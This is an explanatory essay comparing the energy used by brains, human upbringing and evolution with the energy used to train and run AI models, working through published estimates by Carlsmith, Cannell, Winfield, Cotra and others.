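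Carlsmith found arguments about the brain's hardware more persuasive. A spike in the cortex dissipates between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ kT, possibly to send a single bit, so it is a poor candidate for nearly reversible computing. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher he consulted, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the work of one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules per second, so if he is right, 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second would be enough to match it. In the Open Philanthropy report, Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He based the lower figure mainly on models of neurons and doesn't regard the Landauer limit as a clean upper bound.

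An efficient brain would be harder to match, because it would get more computing out of its 20 watts. It would also leave machines less room to improve on it, an implication that started an argument.

### Six orders of magnitude or one

In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity, put the brain about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. Counting one bit for each signal that arrives at a synapse gives a similar figure. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argues in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that this compares the brain with the wrong minimum, because a working computer needs far more energy than kT ln 2 per bit.

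Cannell's argument begins with reliability. Random thermal motion easily flips a bit held in place by an energy barrier of only about 0.02 electronvolts, roughly the Landauer limit. (An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 54 times the limit.) At 0.1 electronvolts the bit still fails about 1% of the time, so he takes one electronvolt as the energy of a reliable bit.

He then applies this to wiring. He treats a wire as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, roughly the size of an electron's wave, and assumes that a signal dissipates up to one electronvolt in each. He estimates that the brain has about a billion metres of wiring. Sending signals through it at ten bits a second would take about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if the signals were less reliable.

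The synapses need a similar amount. Cannell treats a synapse as an analogue device that multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength and outputs the answer as the size of a current. The number of ions in this current fluctuates randomly by about its square root, so a synapse needs roughly 256², or 65,000, ions to tell 256 levels apart (8-bit precision). Cannell rounds this up to 100,000 and notes that it matches estimates of how many ions flow at a typical synapse. Each ion requires a little under 0.1 electronvolts, so all the brain's synapses together need between 0.1 and 1 watt.

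Cannell concludes that the brain is within "an OOM or so" (an order of magnitude) of the limit for its size. His own figures allow a somewhat larger gap, because the two minimums total 0.2 to 2 watts and a 20-watt brain uses 10 to 100 times that.

### Where the argument turns

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a reply to Cannell, disputes all three costs. On reliability, it distinguishes the energy that holds a bit in place from the energy that becomes heat when the bit is erased. A machine can recover most of the holding energy, so even a very reliable bit doesn't have to dissipate more than kT ln 2.

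Jun and colleagues' experiment supports the reply, because lowering and raising the ridge that held their bead in place wasted almost no energy, but only when the cycles were very slow. The reply leaves out the energy needed for speed and precision. Neurons also don't recover the energy they use to signal. Once an ion has flowed through a membrane, its energy has become heat, and a pump must use fresh ATP to move the ion back. Cannell's assumption is a fair description of brains and ordinary chips, but it isn't a law of physics.

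On synapses, the reply notes that a machine need not multiply with analogue currents. It puts Cannell's analogue multiplication at about 6,000 electronvolts and the minimum for a digital one at less than 0.32. The digital figure is too low because it leaves out the intermediate steps. Erasing the 512 bits that Carlsmith cites would take 9.5 electronvolts at the Landauer limit, still about 600 times less than the analogue figure. But if each bit takes one electronvolt and also needs the roughly ten wire segments that Cannell assumes for a transistor, the total rises to about 5,000 electronvolts. So the disagreement about synapses mostly results from the disagreements about reliability and wires.

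Cannell's 8-bit precision is also open to doubt. He cites measurements that put the average synapse in one brain region at about 5 bits. Each bit of precision removed cuts the number of ions fourfold, so if all synapses had 5-bit precision, their minimum would fall by a factor of 64. He replies that a minority of very precise synapses accounts for most of the total. But Levy and Calvert estimated that computation in the cortex actually uses 0.1 to 0.2 watts, which is at the very bottom of the range Cannell gives as the minimum. If they and Cannell mean the same thing by computation, his minimum is probably too high.

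Wires are the hardest part of the argument to settle. The reply compares moving a bit to a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Light and superconductors can also carry signals with very little loss. Cannell accepts this, but he considers superconductors impractical for the foreseeable future and light too bulky for the short connections inside a chip, because its wavelength is about a thousand times an electron's. He may well be right, but this is a forecast about engineering rather than a thermodynamic limit.

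Cannell largely conceded the point about wording. He said he had meant the limit for conventional, irreversible computers and should say so more carefully. With that qualification, the brain could be within a factor of 10 to 100 of that limit and still be millions of times above the Landauer limit for the bits it needs to erase.

Ion channels in a neuron's membrane sometimes open at random, and a thin axon has too few of them for the errors to average out. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, calculated that axons become impossibly noisy at a width of 150 to 200 nanometres, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. The brain's thinnest axons are already close to that. Laughlin expects diminishing returns from further improvement rather than a hard limit. This evidence concerns brains built from ion channels, which evolution cannot easily replace but engineers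 don't have to use in machines.

### Progress past human level

Cannell cares about the gap because it affects how fast AI could progress. If the brain is a million times less efficient than practical hardware could be, chips could still improve a millionfold after matching it. He estimates that this would take perhaps two decades at the rate of progress when he was writing, though AI systems that improve their own hardware might do it much faster. At the 40% a year that Epoch AI reports for energy efficiency, it would take about 41 years without such help. If the brain is already near the practical limit, hardware that matches it will have made most of the possible gains, and Cannell expects slower progress beyond human level. He also expects efficient machines to resemble brains, with memory and computing in the same place.

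Cannell's conclusion about speed doesn't follow from the brain's efficiency alone. Critics in the discussion of the reply pointed out that progress could also come from better software or more chips. Cannell thinks the brain's software is fairly efficient too, but admits that this part of his case is "softer and less quantitative". A limit on computing per joule also doesn't limit how many joules a machine can use. By his own estimate, a brain-like machine that used 10 watts at the brain's speed would use about 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster. Cooling something that small would be very difficult, but 10 kilowatts is not much power for a data centre.

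The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the brain's efficiency is a poor guide to how efficient a machine must be to be useful. Food is scarce for animals, so evolution tends to produce efficient designs even where a cruder one would work almost as well. Aircraft became useful without matching birds in energy per kilometre. A machine that used ten thousand times as much energy per computation as a brilliant mathematician, but was smarter and thought a thousand times faster, would still transform the world. Kokotajlo also estimated that energy made up less than a tenth of the cost of computing in 2022, so chip designers had good reason to trade some efficiency for speed or cheaper manufacture.

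Cannell answered that a machine a billion times less efficient than the brain would be too expensive to train. Kokotajlo agreed, and neither thought a factor of a thousand would be prohibitive. Cannell estimated that human-level AI on 2021 chips would need about a kilowatt per agent, a hundred times the power he assumes for a brain, with electricity and cooling costing around $2,000 a year. At a kilowatt each, the New Carlisle data centre could run about a million such agents.

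## Does training an AI take more energy than raising a person?

The brain's 20 watts and Cannell's kilowatt per agent include only the power used in operation. They exclude the energy used to raise the person or train the model, which Sam Altman brought up in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. His interviewer had mentioned claims that one ChatGPT question uses as much energy as several phone charges, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026).

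Altman made two points that people often confuse (Business Today, 2026). First, he objected that critics compare the energy of training a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question, which leaves out the 20 years of food and the many ancestors behind each person. Second, he proposed leaving training out on both sides and comparing the energy a trained model and a person each use to answer a question. His view that AI had probably caught up applied only to that comparison. He offered no figures for it, and he accepted that AI's total energy use is a fair concern.

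One reply, in Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons ‘unfair’ bleats Sam Altman* (2026), is that if a person's energy total includes human evolution and the growth of science, AI's total should too, because people invented computers. This seems right, and it means that the energy our ancestors used cancels out of the comparison, however large it was. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist at the software company Zoho, objected to equating technology with human beings at all. That objection is moral and doesn't depend on the energy totals.

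### Twenty years of food

Over 20 years, a 20-watt brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, and a whole body at 100 watts uses about 17,500. The whole-body figure is slightly high, since 100 watts is an adult's average and small children use less. It is probably still the better one to compare with training, because a child needs a body to learn by moving about and handling things.

Both figures cover only the energy in the food itself, not the energy used to run tractors, heat homes or drive school buses. Dividing a country's total energy use by its population is a rough way to include these. Epoch AI does this for the United States to give a sense of scale for AI training, and its inputs work out to about 81,000 kilowatt-hours per person per year. Over twenty years, that is 1.6 million kilowatt-hours, more than 90 times the energy in the food.

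### What a training run uses

Companies have not published the full training energy of several recent frontier models, as *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, so outsiders estimate it. The usual formula, which *Position* (2026) sets out, is

energy = chip-hours × average power per chip × overhead,

where the overhead covers cooling and losses in power supply. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 starts from 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip draws at most 700 watts and about three-quarters of that on average during training. Epoch AI multiplies by 2.03 for the other hardware in the servers and the network, then by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion. The product is the 310 gigawatt-hours already mentioned, or 310 million kilowatt-hours. The chip-hours are the shakiest part, because Epoch AI inferred them from what is known about the previous model,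 Grok 3, and from assumptions about how much xAI scaled up.

The same formula helps check unsourced figures. Some popular articles say that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took 50,000 kilowatt-hours, which is the food energy of about three childhoods. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates that the run took 57 million chip-hours on Nvidia's A100s. An A100 is rated at 400 watts, so the chips alone would have used up to 23 million kilowatt-hours, more than 450 times the popular figure. Someone may have written kilowatt-hours instead of megawatt-hours, since 50,000 megawatt-hours would be much closer to this estimate.

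Developers who publish their own energy figures still have to assume some of the inputs. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open Swiss language model, puts the training of the first Apertus at roughly 5 gigawatt-hours. The developers counted their chip-hours but assumed that each chip drew 560 watts.

| Training run | Energy | Childhoods of food at 17,500 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Noor, 13 billion parameters | 23,000 kWh | 1.3 |
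| Apertus, first version | 5 million kWh | 290 |
| GPT-4, chips only, at full rated power | 23 million kWh | 1,300 |
| Grok 4, whole facility | 310 million kWh | 17,700 |

(Noor is an Arabic language model, and its figure comes from *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*.)

If a childhood includes all the energy an American uses over those years, training Grok 4 took as much energy as about 190 childhoods, rather than 17,700. This comparison slightly understates Grok 4's energy use, because the American figure counts the fuel burned in power stations, while the Grok 4 figure counts only the electricity generated.

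All four rows leave out most of the computing used to develop a model. For the newer Apertus, the logged production runs used about 2 million of the project's 9 million allotted chip-hours. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs made up less than a quarter of what OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent on computing for research and development. If xAI is similar, developing Grok 4 took more than 1,200 gigawatt-hours. The rows also leave out the energy used to make the chips.

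Training a frontier model takes between a hundred and a hundred thousand times as much energy as raising a person, depending on what counts as raising a person. This range doesn't apply to small models.

### A generation for ten billion parameters

*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of what AI hardware could still learn from biology, estimates the energy used in various kinds of human learning by multiplying their length by the whole body's 100 watts. By this estimate, 25 years of life, about a generation, takes as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters. Twenty-five years at 100 watts is 22,000 kilowatt-hours.

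The Noor figure in the table agrees well with this, at 23,000 kilowatt-hours for a slightly larger model. But the size of a model settles only half the matter. A standard approximation for the arithmetic in a training run is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. Noor read 150 billion tokens. Had it read a hundred times as many, it would have needed about a hundred times the energy with no change in its size. The smaller Apertus model has 8 billion parameters, and its latest round of training took about 225,000 chip-hours, or 126,000 kilowatt-hours at 560 watts. That is nearly six of Olin-Ammentorp's generations, and it only extended the training of a model that already existed. His equivalence therefore holds for a small model trained on rather little text, and gets worse for the machine as the text grows.

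Olin-Ammentorp takes the comparison as evidence of an extreme gap in how efficiently brains and machines learn. Such a gap may exist, but the energy figures alone can't establish it, because a 25-year-old and a 10-billion-parameter model have learned very different things. The model has also usually read far more than anyone could in a lifetime.

### The same task, done twice

Altman proposed leaving out training and comparing the energy an AI and a person each use to answer a question. In a June 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), he had written that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. Altman didn't explain what the figure covered, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that it predates GPT-5. A whole human body uses that much energy in about 12 seconds.

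Olin-Ammentorp tried the comparison word by word. People talk at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses

20 watts × 60 seconds ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word.

For the machines, he used published measurements of 12 language models running on recent Nvidia chips and assumed two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than the brain. This supports Altman, though counting words is an odd way to measure work. If a model writes three pages where a person would write one good sentence, the extra length greatly increases its total energy use but not its energy per word.

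The models' advantage also depends on having plenty of customers. A chip spends much of its energy fetching the model's parameters from memory, and it can fetch them once for a whole batch of requests. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token as roughly

m + k ÷ b,

where b is the number of requests in the batch, m is what each extra one adds and k is the cost of fetching. Suppose k is a hundred times m. One user alone then costs 101m per token, while a hundred users together cost 2m each. The brain always works for a single user and has no such discount to lose.

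AI compares less favorably on programming. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analyzed eight weeks of his logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The 1,138 prompts he typed led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of those tokens were earlier context that the agent re-read at each step. Anthropic doesn't publish energy use per token, so he applied three sets of published assumptions, which gave totals between 70 and 330 kilowatt-hours. His best estimate is 170 kilowatt-hours, or about 150 watt-hours per prompt.

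*Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) uses a similar method. It starts from estimates of the energy used by an ordinary chat question, converts them to energy per token, and multiplies by the token counts in Couch's own logs. Hausfather cites Couch's result as 41 watt-hours for a median session, compared with about 600 for his own. The results differ because Hausfather gave the agent more work, with a median session of around ten million tokens compared with Couch's 592,000. Both results come to 0.06 or 0.07 thousandths of a watt-hour per token.

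Hausfather's agents used 3 kilowatt-hours on an average day. His body, at 100 watts, would have used 2.4 kilowatt-hours over the same day. He was still at his desk, so the agents' energy use added to his own.

### Whose living costs?

Should a comparison include the energy a person uses for digestion, body heat and sleep? Olin-Ammentorp counts the brain's full 20 watts, arguing that the brain's activities beyond the task are not optional. The obvious objection is that the person keeps eating whether or not they do the task, so giving it to a machine saves almost none of that energy.

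Both positions make sense because they answer different questions. The energy needed to have a worker available should include what the person uses to live, and arguably what it took to raise them. But when someone gives a task to a machine, one should count only the extra energy the person would have used to do it, which for the brain is the one additional watt drawn by hard thinking.

The table shows how much the choice matters. The figures are based on a working life of 80,000 hours (40 years at 2,000 hours a year) and leave out the AI's training. Each time is how long a task would have to take a person for the machine to use less energy.

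| What counts as the person's energy | Watt-hours per hour of work | Short answer (0.34 Wh) | Agent task (150 Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain's extra power for hard thinking | 1 | 20 minutes | 150 hours |
| Whole brain | 20 | 1 minute | 7.5 hours |
| Whole body | 100 | 12 seconds | 1.5 hours |
| Whole body and a share of upbringing | 320 | 4 seconds | 28 minutes |
| All the energy an average American uses, from birth to age 60 | 61,000 | 0.02 seconds | 9 seconds |

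Altman's claim is true for short answers on most of these rows, since few people could write a decent paragraph in 12 seconds. It's much less clear for agents, because it depends on how long the job would take a person. An agent that does a programmer's full day of work in one prompt uses less energy than the programmer on every row but the top one, while an agent that renames some files uses less than a person perhaps on the last row, but on no others.

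The top row makes the machine look a little worse than it is in practice, because people mostly do this kind of work at a computer, which also uses energy. Hausfather estimates that his laptop draws about 50 watts. Spending an hour less at the desk would save fifty times as much energy from the laptop as from the brain.

### How many tasks pay for the training?

When training is included again, the biggest difference between people and AI models is that raising a person produces one worker, while a single training run produces a model that can run in as many copies as there are chips for.

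Grok 4's final training run used as much energy as the food eaten in 17,700 childhoods. If its copies did the lifetime work of more than 17,700 people, training would take less energy per worker than raising a person. But companies tend to replace a frontier model within a year or so, while a person works for 40 years. A model used for one year would have to do the work of about 700,000 people in that year to reach the same total. People also keep learning as they work, as Olin-Ammentorp points out, whereas a present-day model mostly needs further training to learn more.

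The break-even can also be worked out per task. Let T be the energy of training, e the energy the machine uses on each task and h the energy a person would use. The machine has repaid its training after

n = T ÷ (h − e)

tasks. Take a question that would occupy a person for five minutes, and count the body and a share of the upbringing, so that h is 27 watt-hours. With e at 0.34, the 310 gigawatt-hours are repaid after about 12 billion answers. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky, so a service of that size would get there once each of them had asked a dozen such questions. Charging the model for all of its development, at four times the final run, raises this to four dozen.

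For an agent task that replaces an hour of work, the person's energy use, h, is 320 watt-hours and the machine's, e, is 150, so the energy saved equals the energy used in training after about 1.8 billion tasks. But if h includes only the energy the person's body uses during that hour, it is 100 watt-hours. The machine then uses more energy than the person on every task, so no amount of use can offset the training energy.

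### AlphaGo's sandwich

People made this comparison with the board game Go long before chatbots. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Winfield estimates in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence* that Lee burned about 170 Calories in a two-hour game, roughly the energy in an egg sandwich, and that AlphaGo used around 50,000 times more.

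The first number is about 100 watts, as one would expect for a whole body. But if AlphaGo used 50,000 times as much power as Lee, it drew 5 megawatts, enough to run 7,000 of the H100 chips that trained Grok 4. That seems far too much for one Go program in 2016. The 50,000 may originally have compared AlphaGo with a 20-watt brain. In that case, AlphaGo drew 1 megawatt, or 10,000 times the power of Lee's whole body.

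Winfield uses the match to illustrate a conjecture that any serious simulation of a complex system takes more energy than the system itself uses. This may well be true of simulations, but AlphaGo played Go by its own methods rather than by simulating Lee Sedol. A machine that does a job by its own methods can use more or less energy than a human, as the language models did in Olin-Ammentorp's word count.

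AlphaGo won despite using far more power than its human opponent, whatever the exact ratio. Its electricity use would have limited its play only if a program that strong had needed more power than DeepMind could get. Likewise, energy limits a training run only if the run needs more than the developer can get. Training Grok 4 took as much energy as the food for 17,700 childhoods, which reflects xAI's costs in 2025 and perhaps how wasteful its methods were.

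Comparing the energy used to train an AI and to raise a person can't reveal a ceiling on machine intelligence, because a working system may have used more energy than its abilities require. Establishing a ceiling would take evidence that no method could do the job with less. The energy used in raising a child doesn't provide that evidence, since most of it goes to keeping a body warm and moving. Hausfather cites a Google report that the energy used by a median prompt to its Gemini model fell 33-fold in a single year. If the later answers were no worse, the earlier median prompt used at least 33 times the minimum energy needed.

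## How much energy did evolution spend, and must AI spend it too?

Sam Altman counted evolution as part of training a human but gave no figure for its energy. The roboticist Alan Winfield had already estimated it in 2014, in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, at between about 8,000 and 5.7 × 10¹² exajoules (EJ). An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules, and the world uses about 100 EJ of electricity a year. Winfield wanted to show that producing a human-level AI by evolving simulated creatures would take far too much energy. His figures also seem to support a broader claim, that no machine can become intelligent on much less energy than evolution used.

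### Sunlight and ancestors

The upper figure is roughly all the energy that living things have taken from sunlight. Photosynthesis captures about 3,000 EJ a year, half of it in the sea. Winfield assumes this rate for the 390 million years since plants spread across the land, and half that rate for the three billion years before. Evolution can't have used more than this total, because it covers every organism that ever lived and includes some energy that became fossil fuel.

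For the lower figure he counts only our direct ancestors. He divides the line leading to humans into seven stages, from single cells to hominids, and for each one multiplies

energy an individual uses before it reproduces × number of generations × population.

All seven rows of Winfield's table overstate the energy tenfold, so his inputs add up to about 790 EJ rather than 8,000. An early mammal, for example, uses 73,000 kilojoules before it reproduces at ten weeks. Over 750 million generations of 10,000 animals each, that comes to about 550 EJ, but the table gives 5,475.

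The slip matters less than the population sizes, which Winfield admits are little more than guesses, whereas an animal's energy use follows fairly well from its weight. With a million early mammals alive at a time instead of 10,000, the total would be 70 times higher. He also leaves out the plants and insects that our ancestors depended on. Winfield thinks we cannot know how much of life on Earth was necessary for humans to evolve, and his upper bound is seven billion times his lower one.

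### A million simulated humans

For artificial evolution he uses the formula

E = g × p × e,

where g is the number of generations, p is the population and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one creature. Winfield (2014), in *Estimating the energy cost of evolution*, a blog post about the paper, puts e at 0.1 EJ for a creature with a human-sized brain. He then multiplies by a million to cover generations, populations, other species that must evolve alongside, and runs that fail. The result is 100,000 EJ, or nearly 200 years of the world's total energy use at the 2010 rate of 539 EJ.

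Both inputs are doubtful. The estimate of e starts from a real kind of experiment, in which a workstation takes ten hours and 9,000 kilojoules to evolve a controller of about 100 artificial neurons for a simple robot. Winfield estimates that a human brain is 10¹⁰ to 10¹² times as complex, and 9,000 kilojoules times 10¹⁰ is about 0.1 EJ. But the 9,000 kilojoules covered the whole experiment, with 100 robots in each of 1,000 generations, or 90 joules per robot. If this is how he got 0.1 EJ, he counted the generations and the population twice, and e should be at least a thousand times smaller. He does expect complex creatures to need longer tests, which would raise e. As a rough check, running 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 20 years at Grok 4's energy per operation would take a little over 10¹² joules, about 70,000 times less than 0.1 EJ.

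The factor of a million, by contrast, is probably too low. Winfield calls it very optimistic, and even the simple robot experiment needed 100,000 tests. His own table lists 400 million individuals in the hominid stage alone.

| Estimate | Energy (EJ) | Equivalent in Grok 4 training runs |
|---|---|---|
| All the energy photosynthesis has captured | 5.7 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Artificial evolution of a human-level AI | 100,000 | 90 million |
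| Line leading to humans, as printed | 8,000 | 7 million |
| Line leading to humans, recalculated | 790 | 700,000 |
| Grok 4's final training run | 0.0011 | 1 |

Even if the 100,000 EJ figure were right, it would apply only to making an AI by evolution. Winfield lists designing an AI and reverse-engineering the brain as alternatives, and he thinks human-level AI almost certainly won't require repeating natural evolution from scratch.

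### Ten to the forty-first

Other writers have measured evolution in computation instead of energy. The best-known figure comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which used several comparisons with biology ("biological anchors") to forecast when companies could afford to train an AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation. She assumed that the average ancestor had about as much brain as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at a time:

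10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

That is 2 × 10¹⁴ times the computation in Grok 4's final training run. At Grok 4's energy per operation, it would use all the world's electricity for about two billion years. At the Landauer limit, with 16 bits erased per operation, it would use 46 years' worth, so most of the two billion years is due to present chips using far more energy than the limit.

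Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had made a similar estimate from insects. They assumed 10²⁵ neurons in the world's animals and asked what it would take to simulate a billion years of them within one year. They got 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. (The neuron models they list would make the lower end 10³⁴.) They expected clever methods to reduce this greatly, because much of evolution's work goes into things like immune systems and it keeps producing mutations that always kill. But they couldn't say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

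Sempere objects that Cotra's number includes the brains but not the world they lived in, which a simulation would also have to compute. That extra computation could be trivial or enormous. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculate that a world as simple as the video game Minecraft would add only about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP over a billion years, while one blogger's proposal to simulate living things and their surroundings atom by atom would need 10⁶⁰. They also describe Ege Erdil's estimate of 10⁴⁵ FLOP, which converts the energy Earth receives from the Sun into computation at the Landauer limit, with large deductions for inefficiency.

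*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 critique, objects that nematodes account for over 90% of the total, although their thinking had no bearing on how humans evolved. The objection is fair, and the total depends heavily on which animals we count. Suppose we count 10,000 ancestors at a time, Winfield's guess for mammals, and generously give each a human brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the whole period. The total is then 10³⁵ FLOP, a millionth of Cotra's.

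Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the evolution anchor made little difference to Cotra's forecast, which centred on the 2050s and now looks too late. The forecast was off mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected better methods to make each FLOP about 30% more productive every year, but the actual improvement was about 200% a year.

Cotra also used 10⁴¹ as a rough upper bound, whereas an argument for an energy limit on AI needs a lower bound. She reasoned that if people matched evolution's computation, they could probably produce something as intelligent as a human, and she gave the figure a weight of only 10%.

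### Perhaps we were lucky

All these totals describe a single planet where evolution produced human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that we would observe this success however unlikely it was. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produced such intelligence, everyone who wondered about the odds would live on one of the planets that did. In that case, anyone who tried to replay evolution with Earth's energy would almost certainly fail.

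Philosophers disagree on what our existence implies about the odds that intelligence evolves. On one view, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers there are. Since all of them live on planets where evolution produced intelligence, finding ourselves on such a planet is no evidence about how hard that was. On another view, our existence is also evidence for theories on which more observers exist, so it strongly suggests that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who held the second view should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it does, even despite overwhelming contrary evidence, which seems a good reason to be wary of that view.

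Evidence from other branches of the tree of life is more useful than evidence from our own, because our existence did not require those branches to become intelligent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved good memories and tool use independently of us, and crows and elephants also became intelligent independently. This makes it less likely that we were lucky to evolve such abilities. We may still have been lucky at an earlier step, before the lineages divided, such as the evolution of the first neurons, or at a later one, between an ape's abilities and ours.

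Erdil estimated that allowing for luck would multiply the computation needed by a factor of between one and a million. His upper figure is hard to rely on because it depends on a model of how often civilisations arise in the universe. The possibility of luck makes evolution's total a less safe upper bound for someone repeating the search, but it doesn't mean that a machine must repeat it.

### What the energy bought

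Even if Earth was typical, most of the energy went into keeping warm, finding food and growing bodies that something else ate. The lasting product was a small amount of genetic information. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) puts the human genome at about 700 megabytes. At least 7% of it is under selection, meaning that small changes there tend to do harm. That 7% is 49 megabytes, about as much as the text of 80 books. On the recalculated lower bound of 790 EJ, each of those bits took 2 × 10¹² joules, about as much energy as the food for thirty childhoods. The Landauer limit for erasing enough memory to hold the entire genome is 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ joules.

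Peck and Waxman warn that counting sites under selection is unreliable. In their extreme example, a bacterium has 5 million sites in its genome, and the effect of each site depends on all the others. Starting from a random genome, evolution stops after about 17 improvements because every further single change lowers fitness. Selection now protects every site, so the count gives 10 million bits, even though almost the whole genome is as random as it was at the start.

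In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura argued that selection can add at most one bit of information per generation if the population doubles each time and half of it dies. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) defends a similar limit of log₂(n/2) bits per generation, where n is the number of offspring per couple. With four offspring, the limit is one bit for all traits combined, so the brain gets less than that.

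The physicist David MacKay disagreed. In his model, each of G sites in the genome is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Random genomes differ in fitness by about √G, so removing the worse half raises the average by a similar amount. Sex then reshuffles the genes and restores the variation. With 10⁸ sites, selection can add about 10,000 bits per generation. Worden calls the model absurd because the effects of genes do not simply add up. If one enzyme in a chain of reactions fails, the whole chain fails.

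Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They define information by how far selection shifts the likely outcomes of evolution away from what chance alone would produce. For a population of N,

bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C,

where C measures, in bits, how unequally individuals reproduce, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 where selection acts on both parents. With a population of 10,000 and a C of 0.001, a sexual species can gain up to 20 bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues explain that the older limits were too strict because they assumed strong selection, which gains the least information for a given C. Weak selection on many genes at once is more efficient, and genetic studies find that many traits do depend on large numbers of genes with small effects. That is some support for MacKay,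 though not for his 10,000 bits.

Winfield assumes 400,000 generations since our line split from the other apes. One bit of information per generation would add up to 50 kilobytes, and 20 bits per generation would add up to one megabyte. Both amounts are far too small to specify what an adult knows, since the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses and even one bit for each would take 12,000 gigabytes. The genome provides a brain that can learn, and that brain acquires the details during childhood while running on 20 watts.

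### A signal for every parameter

Selection acts on a genome only through the number of offspring the organism leaves, which is one number for a whole life. If an animal with one excellent mutation and three bad ones dies early, nothing in its death distinguishes the good mutation from the bad ones. Gradient descent, the method that trains AI models, calculates which way to move every parameter and how much difference that would make. Testing a trillion parameters one at a time would take about a trillion runs of the model at each step. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm, does the calculation for all trillion with roughly the computation of three runs.

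The trillion answers contain no more information about the world than the batch of data behind them, but gradient descent uses that data far better than selection could. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that human methods would be only about as efficient as natural selection. Ahuja and Schmidt report that the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn reduced the anchor's weight to 3% because he thought evolutionary algorithms were inefficient.

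However, gradient descent adjusts parameters within a design that people have chosen, while evolution also had to find the design of the brain. Jennifer Lin, another critic of Cotra's report, argues that there might be many more possible designs than AI researchers have searched.

### Text that somebody else paid for

Perhaps gradient descent seems to need little energy only because evolution and human culture already did the part that needed the most. Language models learn mostly from what people have written. Evolution had to produce those people, and they needed thousands of years of trial and error to learn things worth writing down. A model trained on this text benefits from the results without using that energy again.

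Whether to include the inherited energy depends on the purpose of the total. A history of how intelligence arose on Earth should include it. A limit on future AI should count only the energy that people have yet to spend, because training the next model does not require human evolution to happen again. Copying a library takes very little energy and leaves the original intact, so any number of models can use it. Similarly, a student can learn calculus from a textbook without repeating the centuries of mathematics behind it. Even if intelligence could not have first appeared on Earth with less than 790 EJ, that would not set a minimum for AI.

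Inheriting knowledge from human text could also limit AI. A model that learns only to write what people would write might never do better than they do. To do better, it would need knowledge that isn't in the text, and perhaps it could get that only through a search as wasteful as evolution's.

Human history suggests that knowledge can grow with little further evolution. Only a dozen or so generations have lived since Newton, and by Worden's limit, selection can have added at most a few dozen bits in that time. With practically the same genes, people came to know far more than their teachers by learning what earlier people had written and testing new ideas. Even a model trained only on text can combine the knowledge of specialists who never read each other's work.

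Machines have also surpassed people by practising. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, by playing millions of games against itself, so the quality of human play could not have limited its skill. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Companies now train language models in a related way on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests.

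However, learning from checked results shares a weakness with natural selection. A verdict of pass or fail provides at most one bit, no matter how long the attempt was. One commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* puts this kind of training at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less efficient than learning from text, and adds that its benefits have been less general than people expected. The commenter offers no calculation, but the range allows a rough test. Suppose that getting well past human level took as much learning as a run the size of Grok 4's provides from text. This would use four days of the world's electricity at a thousandth of the efficiency, and eleven years' worth at a millionth. The higher figure would be prohibitive on present chips, but it is still tiny compared with the two billion years for Cotra's anchor.

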